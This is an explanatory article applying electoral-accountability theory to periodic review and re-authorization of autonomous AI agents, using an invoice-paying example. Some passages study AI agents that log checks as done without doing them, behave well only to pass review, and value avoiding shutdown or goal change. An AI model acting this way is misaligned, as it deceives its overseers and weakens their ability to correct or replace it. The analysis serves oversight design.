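# Periodic retrospective review as an oversight mechanism for autonomous AI agents

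## Periodic review of AI agents and the comparison with elections

Periodic retrospective review is a method of overseeing autonomous AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks for a person or an organization with little human direction. An agent has authority to act for a limited time, after which someone examines what it has done and decides whether it may continue. Democracies apply a similar rule to elected officials, and political economists have studied for decades when that rule makes officials behave better and when it only replaces bad officials. How much of this research applies to AI agents depends on how closely an agent under review resembles an official facing an election.

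### AI agents and their authority

An AI agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own) together with software that lets the model act over many steps. A chatbot's user asks for text and decides what to do with it, whereas an AI agent receives a goal, works out the steps and carries them out. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026), a law review article on the economics and law of delegating work to such systems, sorts the added software into planning, memory and tools. Planning splits a large task into small ones. Memory is outside storage from which the agent fetches what it needs for the current step. Tools are connections to other programs that let the agent query a search engine, open an organization's private data or make a payment with stored credentials.

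The authority of an AI agent is what its owner permits it to do with those tools: which accounts it may log into, which files it may change, how much it may spend, and when it must first ask a person. This is less than the agent is able to do. An agent with a company's banking credentials can pay anyone, but the company wants it to pay only genuine debts. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) treats the distinction between capability and justified authority as a central concern of governance. Written instructions do not fully define an agent's authority either. Kolt describes a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The user has not specified the platform, the customers or the acceptable ways of marketing to them, so the agent has to use discretion.

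Suppose a company gives an AI agent the more modest job of paying its invoices. For each invoice, the agent checks the order and delivery records to confirm that the company ordered and received the goods, then pays the supplier from the company's bank account. It may pay invoices of up to $10,000 without asking; larger ones go to a clerk. Every 90 days the finance manager reviews the agent's work, and its access to the account lapses unless she renews its authority.

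### What a review does and what other controls do

The finance manager first gathers the log of the AI agent's actions, the bank statements, complaints from suppliers, and the corrections her colleagues had to make. She then judges this record, either against a written standard or by her own view of what the company needs. Finally, she decides on re-authorization, or renewal. She may leave the AI agent's authority as it was, raise the limit to $20,000, cut it to $2,000, or close the account to the agent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* likewise has authority shrink when the evidence for trusting an AI agent deteriorates and grow again when new evidence supports it, up to a ceiling that the owner has declared.

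Ending an AI agent's authority takes some care because work may be under way. For example, a finance manager might withdraw an agent's authority on the evening of day 90, after the agent has proposed a payment that the bank's system is due to submit on day 91. *DelegateEval* (2026), a paper on evaluating platforms for personal AI agents, recommends checking such an action again at submission, under the rules then in force.

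A review does a different job from each of a company's other controls. An evaluation gate is a test that a system must pass before its release, or before its authority continues. Before release there is no conduct to examine, so testers invent invoices and see what the AI agent does with them. The finance manager could repeat this test in her day 90 review, but she would need the log to see what the agent did with real money.

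When each action needs approval, the clerk checks every invoice before the money leaves and can stop the payment, but this takes the labor that the company meant to save. AutoGPT, an early AI agent that Kolt describes, needed its user's consent for certain actions, and its developers planned to relax the requirement as the project progressed. Live monitoring lets the AI agent proceed while a person or a program watches and can interrupt. A periodic review comes too late to stop any payment in the period it covers, but it can reveal a pattern that no single payment shows, such as a supplier's prices rising by two percent a month without anyone agreeing to it.

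*DelegateEval* treats automated checks, spot checks, expert review, approval to send and direct takeover as different interventions, and points out that reviewing a piece of work does not authorize its release. These controls cannot be ranked from weak to strong, and the company in the example could use all of them at once.

A permission can also be revocable without periodic review. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) proposes certificates for high-risk AI systems and treats authorization as a continuing state because the systems and their surroundings change after approval. An authority could suspend or revoke a certificate if a serious incident occurred, the evidence behind the certificate proved inaccurate or incomplete, the system changed beyond its approved scope, or regulators changed their thresholds. Somebody has to notice each of these triggers, whereas a periodic review takes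 place on a set date even when nothing seems to have gone wrong.

### Hidden conduct and hidden characteristics

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. In the example, the company is the principal and the AI agent has the agent's role in this economic sense. Kolt notes, however, that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the standard summary of American agency law, classes computer programs as instruments of their users.

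Moral hazard arises when a principal cannot see an agent's conduct, so the agent may act against the principal's interest. The finance manager can see that an invoice is paid, but she cannot easily see whether the AI agent opened the delivery record or only logged that it had. According to *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), anyone who hands work to an AI agent supplies the objective and receives the output but does not see the choices in between. Those choices may include which language model to use, since an AI agent can pass part of the work to a weaker model.

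Hidden conduct matters mainly when the two parties want different things. In politics they often do, and Gehlbach (2013), in *Political Agency*, attributes this to officials who neither bear all the harm from their decisions nor receive all the benefit. Similarly, an AI agent that pays a forged invoice loses no money of its own.

Adverse selection is the problem that the principal cannot see the agent's lasting characteristics, which economists call its type, and so may keep a bad agent. Type can be a matter of competence. For example, an AI agent may be unable to tell a real invoice from a forgery on the supplier's letterhead, and so will keep accepting forgeries. Type can also be a matter of intent. In *Replacement and Reputation*, a study of whether the power to replace officeholders eventually serves voters, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) distinguish good types, who always exert effort,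 from opportunists, who may shirk. An AI agent that records a check as done without doing it whenever the delivery record is hard to find would count as a bad type in this sense, whatever the cause of the habit.

A review may help with both problems. The discipline effect is the improvement in conduct that comes from the prospect of renewal. If this effect operates in the example, the AI agent opens the delivery record on day 40 because skipping the check could prevent its renewal on day 90. The selection effect is the improvement that comes from keeping better agents and replacing worse ones. In the example, the finance manager finds three forged invoices among the payments and replaces the AI agent with one that catches forgeries. Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, make the same distinction between two benefits of re-election, one "moral-hazard-correcting" and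 the other "adverse-selection-correcting". James Madison had asked for both effects in the *Federalist*, where he wrote that a constitution should first find wise and virtuous rulers and then keep them virtuous while they hold office.

Discipline works only if the prospect of review changes what the agent does beforehand. Selection can work even if the agent doesn't know about the review, but it requires that the agent's type persist, that the agent's record give some evidence of that type, and that a better replacement be available.

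They can also interfere with each other. A bad type that behaves well to win renewal has a record that looks like a good type's, so voters get good conduct for one term but may keep the wrong person for the next. In *Voting*, a set of lecture slides on political economy, Olken describes the opportunistic politician as "fooling" the electorate by behaving well in the first period.

How much a bad type will do to be renewed depends on its continuation value, which is the value of renewal to the agent insofar as it affects the agent's choices. For a politician, this includes salary, status and the chance to carry out a program. A last term is a period after which the agent can no longer be reviewed or renewed.

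### When one party is accountable to another

In *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians*, a chapter first published in 1999, Fearon (2012) defines one party, A, as accountable to another, B, if A is understood to have an obligation to act in some way on B's behalf, and if formal or informal rules let B sanction or reward A for what A does in that role. In this sense, employees are accountable to employers, chief executives to their boards, and elected politicians to their electorates.

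The AI agent that pays invoices meets the first condition reasonably well, at least if a shared understanding among the people involved is enough. The second condition is harder. The finance manager can close the account to the agent, but this is a sanction on the agent, and not just a change in the company's software, only if losing access matters to the agent in a way that affects its choices.

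Waldron (2014), in *Accountability*, disagrees with Fearon about sanctions. He argues that an agent owes the principal an account of the work, either when it is finished or at regular periods during it, and that the principal may change or end the relationship in response. The agent owes this account even when nobody is considering dismissal, because the business belongs to the principal. He adds that the principal should not have to search for the information. An estate agent, for example, must explain what he has done in a form that his client can follow.

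Much of this applies to AI agents even without a theory of their motives, since a company can require a complete and readable log. Even so, Kolt notes that it remains an open scientific question what an AI agent can properly be said to know and whether it reports that knowledge accurately. A duty to give an account will also not produce a discipline effect by itself, because an opportunist who must explain everything but can lose nothing has little reason to change course. Fearon's second condition therefore matters most for discipline.

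### The review as an election

Manin, Przeworski and Stokes (1999) call elections a "contingent renewal" mechanism in their *Introduction* to the volume that contains Fearon's chapter. Officials adopt policies, which produce outcomes under conditions that officials only partly control. At the end of the term, voters judge the outcomes and keep or remove the government. Each part of this process has a counterpart in the example.

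| Election | Review of the AI agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|
| Voters | The company, acting through its finance manager |
| Official in office | The AI agent |
| Term | 90 days |
| Record in office | Action log, bank statements, complaints, corrections |
| Conditions outside the official's control | Suppliers' errors, missing delivery records |
| Challenger | Another AI agent, a newer version, or a human clerk |
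| Re-election | Re-authorization |

In some respects the company is better off than an electorate. Citizens cannot give the government legally binding instructions between elections, which Manin and colleagues count as a permanent feature of representative government. The finance manager can rewrite the AI agent's instructions at any time, and she can shut it down on day 12. She also decides alone, while voters disagree among themselves, and Waldron observes that elections exist partly to settle such disagreements.

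Differences in incentives could also undermine the comparison. Models of elections assume that officials want to stay in office. Maskin and Tirole, for example, suppose that an official values the perquisites of the job or enjoys having influence. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* states that AI agents do not inherently respond to career or reputational incentives, or face penalties as human decision makers do. The word "inherently" allows that training or instructions might produce such a response. Kolt, however, warns that rewards for good conduct might not change how an AI agent pursues its goal. The vendor who sells the AI agent surely wants the contract renewed, but the vendor and the agent make different choices.

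The AI agent may also change between reviews. Voters who re-elect a senator on her record rely on getting the same senator. In the example, if the vendor replaces the underlying language model on day 60, or an employee edits the instructions, the 90-day record describes two systems, only one of which is still running. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* finds the problem of authority even more acute for AI agents that learn or modify themselves while in use.

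Unlike a senator, an AI agent can also be copied. The company may run ten copies of its agent at busy times, and a thousand other companies may use the same one. A finance manager who ends the authority of one copy and starts another from the same model, with the same instructions, has not really replaced the agent. But a weakness that one company discovers is evidence for all the others, whereas one senator's faults are rarely evidence about other senators. AutoGPT could also create further AI agents to help with its tasks, in which case the reviewer has to decide whose conduct the record contains.

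Discipline depends on the agent expecting good work to bring renewal and bad work to end it, but on day 90 the finance manager has good reason to decide by what she expects next. She will be inclined to keep a careless AI agent if it is still the best product on the market, and to drop a careful one if a better product came out last week. Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu (2018) report that some readers have drawn a similar argument from Fearon's chapter, that forward-looking voters will always choose the candidate from whom they expect more, so they would not want to follow a rule of punishing poor performance when the time came. Aruoba et al. reply that the conflict disappears when the candidates' types differ precisely in whether they are subject to moral hazard, because bad conduct is then a sign of a bad type, and the voter who punishes it is also choosing well for the future.

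Duggan and Martinelli's *Electoral Accountability and Responsive Democracy* assumes that neither voters nor politicians can commit to future choices. Unlike an electorate, a company might be able to commit itself by programming the bank connection to shut off once an audit finds more than five skipped checks in a term, which would leave the finance manager no decision to make on day 90. But the company could also delete that rule, and it will be most tempted to do so when the AI agent has exceeded the limit and the company has no better replacement for the agent.

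## How elections discipline officials and how they select them

Early formal models of elections assumed that all politicians had the same abilities and preferences. Voters therefore gained nothing from choosing between candidates and could use an election only to influence the conduct of whoever held office. The basic condition for discipline comes from these models. In later models, politicians differ in ways voters cannot directly observe, so voters can also use elections to select better politicians, which can weaken discipline.

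### Setting a standard for identical officials

In *The Control of Politicians*, Barro (1973) considers an official who decides how much the government spends. Citizens agree on the amount they want, but the official prefers to spend more because he can overpay contractors and recover part of the overpayment through campaign contributions, lecture fees or business for his law firm. Barro calls these gains political income. Voters can see this spending, so they set a ceiling and re-elect the official only if he stays under it.

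The official can take the largest political income available and leave at the election, or he can hold back now and serve again. Barro shows that he holds back if the income he gives up this term is less than the discounted value of the next term, which is his salary plus political income, minus what he would earn in an ordinary job. Suppose he can take at most 100 per term, his salary is 50, an ordinary job pays 80, and he values income next term at 0.8 of income now. The next term is then worth 50 + 100 − 80 = 70 to him, or 56 after discounting. Voters can make him give up as much as 56 of the 100, but if they demand more, he takes the full 100 and leaves.

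Voters can get more restraint from an official when the salary is higher. At a salary of 60, he will give up 64. They get less when terms are longer, because the reward for restraint arrives later. If the office is worth no more to him than the ordinary job, no ceiling will restrain him.

Voters in Barro's model know what the official did, but in Ferejohn's *Incumbent performance and electoral control* (1986) they know only how well off they are. The official first learns how favorable conditions are and then chooses his effort, and the voters' well-being is the product of the two. They re-elect him if their well-being reaches a standard. He never does more than the standard requires, and he does nothing when conditions are so poor that reaching it would take more effort than the office is worth to him.

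The standard can therefore be too high as well as too low. Suppose that conditions are equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and that keeping office is worth an effort of 0.8 to the official after discounting. With a standard of 0.4, he needs an effort of 0.5 when conditions are 0.8, and an effort of 0.8 when conditions are 0.5. In worse conditions he gives up. Voters get 0.4 half the time, or 0.2 on average. With a standard of 0.6, he gives up unless conditions reach 0.75, and the voters' average falls to 0.15. A standard of 0.2 keeps him working three quarters of the time, but voters then get only 0.2, so their average is again 0.15. A finance manager who tolerates no errors is like the voters who set a standard of 0.6, because an AI agent that cannot pass in a quarter with many missing delivery records has no reason to try.

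Two further results in Ferejohn's article bear on reviews. Voters' control over officials weakens when a defeated party has a good chance of returning at the next election, because losing is then a lighter punishment. A company that brings a dismissed AI agent back after one quarter would weaken the threat of dismissal in the same way. Control disappears when voters judge the official only by what they personally received. The official needs just a majority, so voters outside it lower their demands to get in, and voters keep undercutting one another until nobody receives anything. Ferejohn's remedy is for voters to judge the official by an overall result, such as the performance of the whole economy.

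Ferejohn also concluded that voters should hold the standard constant from term to term. Gieczewski and Li found a flaw in that part of the analysis in their comment on his article, *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (2024). Voters do better with standards that become more lenient over time. The prospect of easier terms later makes office more valuable now, so voters can ask for more effort at the start. Acharya, Lipnowski and Ramos likewise find in *Political accountability under moral hazard* that the best incentives change over a career. First-term politicians work hardest and are among the most likely to lose, and good performance makes them safer later. In a 2023 draft of the article, they call it ad hoc to restrict voters to judging only the present term.

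### The condition for discipline

A single comparison underlies these models. Let c be what good conduct costs the agent, V the value of renewal, and δ (delta) the weight that the agent puts on the next term, which is below 1 if the future counts for less. Let qH be the chance of renewal after good conduct and qL the chance after bad conduct. Good conduct gives the agent δqHV − c, and bad conduct gives it δqLV. The agent therefore prefers good conduct, or is at least indifferent, when

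c ≤ δV(qH − qL).

In Barro's model, voters see everything and keep to their rule, so qH is 1 and qL is 0. The cost c is the political income the official gives up, and the inequality becomes Barro's condition.

In the invoice example, suppose that half of the AI agents on the market are conscientious and open every delivery record whatever the consequences. The other half are opportunists, which open the records only if renewal makes it worthwhile. Careful work passes the day 90 review with probability 0.9 rather than 1, because a supplier's mistake can spoil a careful record. Careless work passes with probability 0.3, because the finance manager may miss the skipped checks. She renews every AI agent that passes and replaces every one that fails. If V is 10 and δ is 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.9 × 10 × 0.6, or 5.4. An opportunist will open the records for the whole term if the effort this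 takes is 5.4 or less, in the same units as V. These numbers are assumptions, and whether numbers like them describe any real AI agent is an empirical question.

Strictness alone does not improve discipline, because the inequality depends on qH and qL only through their difference. If a harsh manager passes careful work with probability 0.4 and careless work with probability 0.1, an opportunist will work carefully only if the cost of doing so is at most 2.7. Her decisions after the review matter as much as the review itself. If she keeps half of the AI agents that fail because replacing them is a nuisance, qH rises to 0.95 and qL to 0.65, and the limit is again 2.7.

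### What mimicking does to selection

In 1993, Banks and Sundaram modeled repeated elections with both hidden effort and hidden types. Fearon later made the choice between types central to the theory of accountability. According to Duggan and Martinelli, Banks and Sundaram allowed for many types and an unlimited series of elections, which makes such models hard to solve. Much of the later work uses two periods.

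*A Structural Model of Electoral Accountability* (Aruoba, Drazen and Vlaicu, 2019) gives a simple way to track the effects when officials may serve two terms. Average performance in the first term is a baseline plus discipline. In the second term, it is the baseline plus pure selection, minus a mimicking term for bad types who won reelection by behaving well and then stopped.

The invoice example shows how much mimicry can weaken a passed review as evidence that an agent is conscientious. Suppose that of 100 AI agents, 50 are conscientious and 50 are opportunists. If no opportunists mimic the conscientious agents, 45 conscientious agents and 15 opportunists pass, so an agent that passed is conscientious with probability 45/60, or 0.75. If half of the opportunists mimic, 30 opportunists pass instead of 15, and the probability falls to 45/75, or 0.6.

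| Opportunists that mimic | Share of all agents that pass | Chance that an agent is conscientious after a pass | Chance that an agent is conscientious after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Half | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With full mimicking, the manager learns nothing from the review because all the agents behaved alike, but she may still be better off than without mimicking. Suppose that there are only two terms, that all opportunists are careless in the second, and that she fills each vacancy at random from the market. Without mimicking, 50 percent of the agents work carefully in the first term and 65 percent in the second. With full mimicking, 100 percent work carefully in the first term and 50 percent in the second, a gain of 50 points followed by a loss of 15. She is worse off only if the second term matters more than about three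 times as much as the first, for instance because five times as much money will pass through the account.

The share of mimics is an assumption in the table, but Duggan and Martinelli derive it. In their model, an official chooses the level of some policy, and voters see that level plus random noise. Each type of official has a preferred level and is worse off choosing any other. Voters want more of the policy than below-average types do, so they re-elect an official only if the outcome they see exceeds a cutoff. Some below-average types have two sensible choices. They can stay near their preferred level and more or less give up on re-election, or they can imitate the above-average types. Duggan and Martinelli call the first "taking it easy" and the second "going for broke". A moderate increase would move these officials away from their preferred level and still leave them well short of the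 cutoff.

In their numerical example, the low type prefers a level of 1 and the high type a level of 2. Holding office again is worth 20, and a policy reduces the official's payoff by the square of its distance from the preferred level. The cutoff is about 4.21. The high type chooses 4.98 and wins with probability 0.78. The low type chooses 4.51 with probability 0.79, and then wins with probability 0.62. Otherwise it stays at about 1 and almost certainly loses. The discipline inequality explains why the low type is willing to do either. Moving from 1 to 4.51 reduces its payoff by 3.51 squared, or about 12.3, and a 0.62 chance of reelection is worth about 12.4, which is the same apart from rounding. If the two types were equally common, about 61 percent of the winners would be high types.

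As the value of office, V, grows, the cutoff rises without limit. In this two-type model, the low type then tries to meet the cutoff almost every time, and both types almost always win. Elections therefore still affect conduct but no longer select between types. A larger V can improve an agent's conduct while making it harder for a reviewer to find out what kind of agent she has. It can also make conduct worse when voters want only a moderate amount of a policy, such as economic stimulus, because officials eager to look like high types provide too much of it, a problem close to pandering.

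### Whether the reviewer will carry out the threat

The argument so far assumes that voters keep to their rule. Ferejohn recognized that they cannot bind themselves, and that officials will ignore a threat voters would not want to carry out when the time came. In his model the threat is credible because all politicians are identical, so voters lose nothing by replacing one.

Fearon's argument about forward-looking voters applies once politicians differ. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017) note in *Accountability and Information in Elections* that even a tiny difference in expected future performance can undo voters' threat to remove an incumbent for performing poorly.

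Suppose that AI agents differ only in how well they read invoices, and that all of them skip checks when they can get away with it. The agent in use catches 99 percent of forgeries when it opens the delivery record, and the best alternative catches 97 percent. On day 90, the log shows that the agent in use skipped many checks. The finance manager renews it anyway, because any other agent would have skipped them too and this one reads invoices better. If the agent's choices take account of this, qL is as high as qH and there is no discipline.

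Aruoba and colleagues reply that bad conduct can be a sign of a bad type, which fits the version of the example with conscientious agents and opportunists. If no opportunist mimics a conscientious agent, a failed review lowers the chance that the reviewed agent is conscientious from 0.5 to 0.125. The manager then replaces it for the sake of the next term, and needs no prior commitment to do so.

The reply is correct, but it is weaker when mimicking is common. If every opportunist mimics, an AI agent that fails is as likely to be conscientious as a new one. The manager then has no reason to replace it, and any difficulty in switching is a reason to keep it. Opportunists would then have no reason to mimic, so the threat of replacement stays believable only if some of them remain careless. If nine in ten mimic, for example, a failure lowers the chance that the agent is conscientious to about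 0.38, which still justifies replacing it when switching is easy.

An established reputation causes a similar problem. If opportunists never mimic conscientious agents, an AI agent that has passed two reviews is conscientious with probability 0.9. If it fails the third, that probability falls to 0.56, which is still higher than the 0.5 for a new agent, so a forward-looking manager renews it. An opportunist that passed two reviews by luck could therefore skip every check in its third term and still be renewed.

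A bank connection programmed to close after a failed review would avoid these difficulties, because the manager's expectations about the alternatives would no longer matter. The limit of 5.4 would then hold even if every opportunist mimics or the agent has already passed two reviews. However, the company would sometimes dismiss the better agent. At the third review, it would replace an AI agent that is conscientious with probability 0.56 with one whose probability is 0.5, which seems a small loss if the rule keeps opportunists careful. The rule would be harder to delete if the bank controlled the switch, or if a contract with the vendor imposed a penalty for overriding it.

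A company that can commit to a standard for retention does not have to keep that standard fixed. Kartik and colleagues point to research on contracts with managers, in which a principal who can commit often does best by making the standard more lenient over time. Gieczewski and Li found a shift in the same direction for voters.

### When effort hides type and when it reveals type

Agents can mimic another type only if they know their own. In Ashworth and colleagues' model they do not, so good and bad types choose the same effort. Their effort still affects how much voters can learn, because it changes how much the two types' results differ.

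In this model, the result of a term is f(a, θ) plus luck, where a is effort and θ (theta) is type, either high or low. For a given effort, the gap between the types is f(a, high) − f(a, low). Effort and type are complements between two levels of effort if the gap is at least as large at the higher level, and substitutes if it is at least as large at the lower level. Ashworth and colleagues prove that more effort makes results more informative about type when effort and type are complements, and less informative when they are substitutes. This is because luck obscures a small gap more than a large one.

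They illustrate the definitions with a politician whose type is her relationship with the civil service. Effort and type are complements when she designs an ambitious reform, because her work achieves more if civil servants like her and will put her designs into practice. Effort and type are substitutes when she supervises civil servants to stop them from slacking, because her work achieves less if they are on good terms with her and need less watching. The same task can also change from one to the other as effort increases. A little extra time helps an expert legislator more than a novice who is still learning the basics, but once both are working very hard, it helps the expert less because only finishing touches are left.

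Both cases could arise with invoices. If AI agents differ in whether they can recognize a forged letterhead, opening more documents helps mainly those that can, so careful work makes the difference between agents clearer. If careful work instead means comparing each line of an invoice with the order database, which is mechanical, a strong agent might catch 80 percent of forgeries without the comparison and 97 percent with it, while a weak agent might go from 30 to 95 percent. When the agent has worked diligently for a term, the manager has few losses but can hardly tell which kind of agent she has.

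Extra effort is good for voters in both terms when effort and type are complements, but it may not be when they are substitutes. Ashworth and colleagues construct a case in which it leaves voters worse off. A low-type official produces 0 with minimal effort, 35 with medium effort and 38 with high effort, while a high type produces 36, 37 and 39. Six in ten politicians are high types. The official chooses medium effort if office is worth 5 to her and high effort if it is worth 10, so the higher value raises average first-term output from 36.2 to 38.6. But it also shrinks the gap in output between the types from 2 to 1, so voters make more mistakes, and the chance of a high type in the second term falls from about 0.76 to 0.69. Officials make only minimal effort in the second term because no election follows it, and at that level the types differ by 36. Expected second-term output therefore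 drops from about 27.5 to 24.9.

The total falls only from 63.7 to 63.5, in an example designed to show that a fall is possible. The fall also depends heavily on a second term in which effort collapses and only the politician's type matters. A company that keeps reviewing its AI agent, and keeps getting careful work from it, has less to lose from not knowing the agent's type. Ashworth and colleagues also prove that, when incumbents and challengers come from the same pool, extra effort is always a net benefit if nearly all politicians are of the same type, because voters then gain little from selection.

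A reviewer's strictness is therefore a poor guide to how hard the agent works. In another of their examples, effort and type are complements, and the incumbent has a 0.1 chance of being a high type while the challenger has a 0.8 chance, so the incumbent needs an exceptional result to be re-elected. When she works harder, results become more informative about her type, and a less exceptional result is enough to persuade voters to keep her. Their standard falls from about 5.08 to 4.79.

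### Why the same rules can lead to different conduct

The voters' standard depends on the effort they expect from the official, and the official's effort depends on that standard. The same institutions can therefore support more than one equilibrium (a situation in which each side does the best it can given what the other does).

Ashworth and colleagues show this with the same output figures. Office is now worth 10, high effort costs 5 and medium effort costs 0.5. If voters expect high effort, they re-elect an official who produces at least 38.5. Moving from medium to high effort then raises her chance of re-election by about 0.50, which is worth 5.0 to her and justifies the extra cost of 4.5. If voters expect medium effort, their standard is 36. High effort would then raise her chance by only about 0.42, which is worth 4.2, so she chooses medium effort. The voters' expectations have changed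 qH − qL in the discipline inequality, although the office and its rewards are the same.

Ashworth and colleagues say that a society is in an "accountability trap" if another equilibrium under the same institutions would leave voters better off. They suggest such traps may help explain why countries with similar constitutions are governed so differently. Cynical voters expect little and punish little, and politicians respond by doing little. Raising salaries or changing term lengths may not help, because expectations have to change. This could be why improvements in accountability often come suddenly. But more effort from politicians doesn't always leave voters better off. In the numerical example, voters do slightly better in the equilibrium with medium effort.

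A finance manager who now regards skipped checks as normal for AI agents could be in this kind of trap. She can at least change her standard on her own, whereas millions of voters would have to change their expectations together. A new standard will improve the AI agent's conduct only if it affects whatever determines the agent's choices.

Kartik and colleagues also find several equilibria when the number of terms is unlimited and voters care only about the current term. If effort is a small burden, monitoring is accurate and politicians are patient, there is an equilibrium in which even opportunists always work. But under the same conditions, there are others in which opportunists keep returning to office and shirking. In all of these bad equilibria, voters sometimes dismiss an official whose reputation is better than average.

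The invoice example shows how this can make sense. Suppose an AI agent is conscientious with probability 0.9, and an opportunist with that reputation would now skip its checks. The manager can then expect careful work with probability 0.9. If newly installed opportunists all work carefully, a new agent is certain to be careful, so she replaces the one with the good reputation. An opportunist that expects to be replaced has little reason to protect its good reputation, so it skips the checks.

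When effort is too burdensome or monitoring too poor for any equilibrium to keep opportunists working all the time, a good type eventually stays in office permanently in every equilibrium. Opportunists shirk often enough that voters identify and replace them, and eventually a good type builds a reputation strong enough to survive an occasional bad result. The theorem sets no limit on how long this selection takes, and it assumes that a politician's type never changes and that the pool of candidates includes good types.

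## Whether an AI agent responds to the prospect of review

The condition for discipline, c ≤ δV(qH − qL), depends on how much the agent values renewal, V, and how much weight it gives the next term, δ. An AI agent that pays invoices has no salary, status or political program to lose, and it may handle each invoice as if there were no review on day 90. If V or δ is zero, even a perfectly accurate review will produce careful work only when the agent loses nothing by being careful.

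### What renewal could be worth to an AI agent

Some writers expect the prospect of review to have almost no value as an incentive for AI agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* holds that AI agents have no inherent career or reputational motives. Kolt doubts that they have the self-interest that makes pay and promotion motivate people, and attributes many of their failures to a lack of competence rather than motivation. Threatening not to renew an agent that cannot recognize a forged letterhead will not teach it to do so.

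*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that AI agents respond to incentives because they pursue goals and adapt to obstacles. If a software library is missing, an agent looks for another way to do the task, and if the computer is slow, it moves the work elsewhere. A legal penalty would be another such obstacle, and it would change the agent's conduct provided that it affects the agent's goals and the agent learns of it while working. The argument does not require the agent to respect the law or to be conscious.

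Both views can be right, because an agent without a career may still have a goal that dismissal would frustrate. If the invoice agent's only goal is to process the invoice in front of it, losing access to the bank account on day 90 doesn't affect that goal, so δ is effectively zero. If its goal is to keep the company's suppliers paid all year, dismissal matters only if the replacement would do the job worse. V is then the difference between how well the goal would be achieved if the agent stayed and if another agent took over.

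An AI agent that wants exactly what the company wants should therefore put a negative value on its own renewal if it knows that a better product is available. V is largest for an agent whose goal differs from the company's, since no replacement is likely to pursue that goal. The agents with the most to lose from a review may therefore be the ones the company would most like to replace. Arbel and colleagues describe the same logic as shutdown avoidance and goal preservation. Almost any goal is less likely to be reached if the agent is switched off or someone changes the goal.

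Money is another possible source of V. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models markets in which customers choose AI agents by their records. In each period, an agent can either work honestly, which preserves its reputation and brings in later business, or take some of the money customers have entrusted to it, lose its reputation, and start again from a worse position. Reputation keeps the agent honest if the lost business and the cost of starting again exceed what it would gain by stealing. But a better reputation also brings in more money to steal. Likewise, a finance manager who raises an agent's payment limit from $10,000 to $20,000 makes both renewal more valuable and misuse more profitable.

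The model assumes that the agent weighs these amounts; whether language models do so is not tested. The "agent" may also be the person or firm that controls the software and collects its earnings.

### Anticipation, restriction and training

If the invoice agent's conduct improves after the company introduces a 90-day review, there are three possible explanations, and only one of them is what political economists call discipline.

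One is anticipation, the discipline effect already described. The company tells the AI agent on day 1 that it may lose its access if it skips checks, and on day 40 the agent opens a delivery record partly for that reason.

A review can also change an agent's conduct by restricting what it can do. On day 90 the finance manager cuts the payment limit to $2,000, and from then on the runtime (the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls) blocks any larger payment. The agent's conduct changes whether or not it knew a review was coming. Voters who remove an official likewise change what he can do, but the removal itself does not improve his behavior in office.

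The remaining way a review can change an agent's conduct is through training. The company or the vendor uses the review's results to adjust the model or its instructions, so that conduct that scored well becomes more common. The adjusted version starts work on day 91. This can happen even if no version of the agent anticipated the review.

These can occur together. An agent that expects a lower limit may work more carefully to avoid it, so anticipating the restriction disciplines the agent. They still need separate evidence, because an improvement after day 90 could come from restriction or training alone, while the effect of discipline has to appear earlier, for example on day 40.

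### When a consequence counts as an incentive

*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) proposes three requirements that a consequence must meet for an AI agent to respond to it. Su has in mind personal agents that work for one user for weeks or months.

- An incentive must be contractible. The principal must be able to set it, and the agent must be able to observe it before acting. A payment limit qualifies. The sentence "you will be rewarded" does not, since it has no units and nobody enforces it.
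- It must be contingent on outcomes that someone has verified. If an agent earns a bonus by reporting success, it can earn the bonus without succeeding.
- The agent must consume it, meaning that the incentive must alter what the agent can do, or what it gains, at the moment of decision. A budget that the agent cannot spend has no effect.

A 90-day review can easily meet the first two, because the manager sets the limit and can check the agent's log against bank statements. Consumption is harder, because the rule has to influence the agent on day 40, when it is deciding whether to open a delivery record.

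Su's invariance proposition turns the last requirement into a test. If two incentive schemes leave an agent with the same possible actions and the same payoffs, its best action is the same under both. Su calls this result trivial, but it implies that a new scheme can change an agent's conduct only by changing what the agent can do, what it gains, or what it believes.

An agent's belief about a review matters more than Su's criticism of motivational prompts might suggest. A finance manager who truthfully tells an AI agent about the day 90 review is using only words, but the agent could not anticipate the review without them. Su's proposed runtime similarly gives the agent a short standard record of its tenure, budget, authority, bonus terms and next review. However, the proposition assumes an agent that maximizes a payoff, and it does not establish whether a given language model has a payoff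 in which renewal counts.

### How much weight the future must have

Su also derives the smallest δ that will sustain careful work, which he calls the persistence threshold. An agent earns a bonus for each verified success. Careful work succeeds more often but costs more. Let uH be the agent's expected payoff per term from careful work, after costs, and uL its payoff from careless work. If uH is at least as large as uL, the bonus is enough and the future does not matter. Otherwise the agent works carefully only if

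δ ≥ (uL − uH)/uL.

Suppose the bonus is 10 and someone checks every result. Careful work takes effort worth 7 and succeeds with probability 0.9, so its expected payoff, uH, is 9 − 7 = 2. Careless work takes no effort and succeeds with probability 0.3, so its expected payoff, uL, is 3. An agent with no next term is careless because 3 is more than 2. By Su's formula, an agent is careful if it gives the next term at least a third of the weight it gives this one.

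The proof reaches this result by assuming that a careful agent keeps the relationship forever and that an agent that is careless once receives nothing afterwards, which sets qH to 1 and qL to 0 in the discipline condition. But Su's contract ends the bonuses after a verified failure, and careful work sometimes fails while careless work sometimes succeeds. If the probabilities of survival are 0.9 and 0.3, the same as those of success, the threshold in this example rises from 0.33 to about 0.48, so the future has to matter considerably more to the agent when the review makes mistakes.

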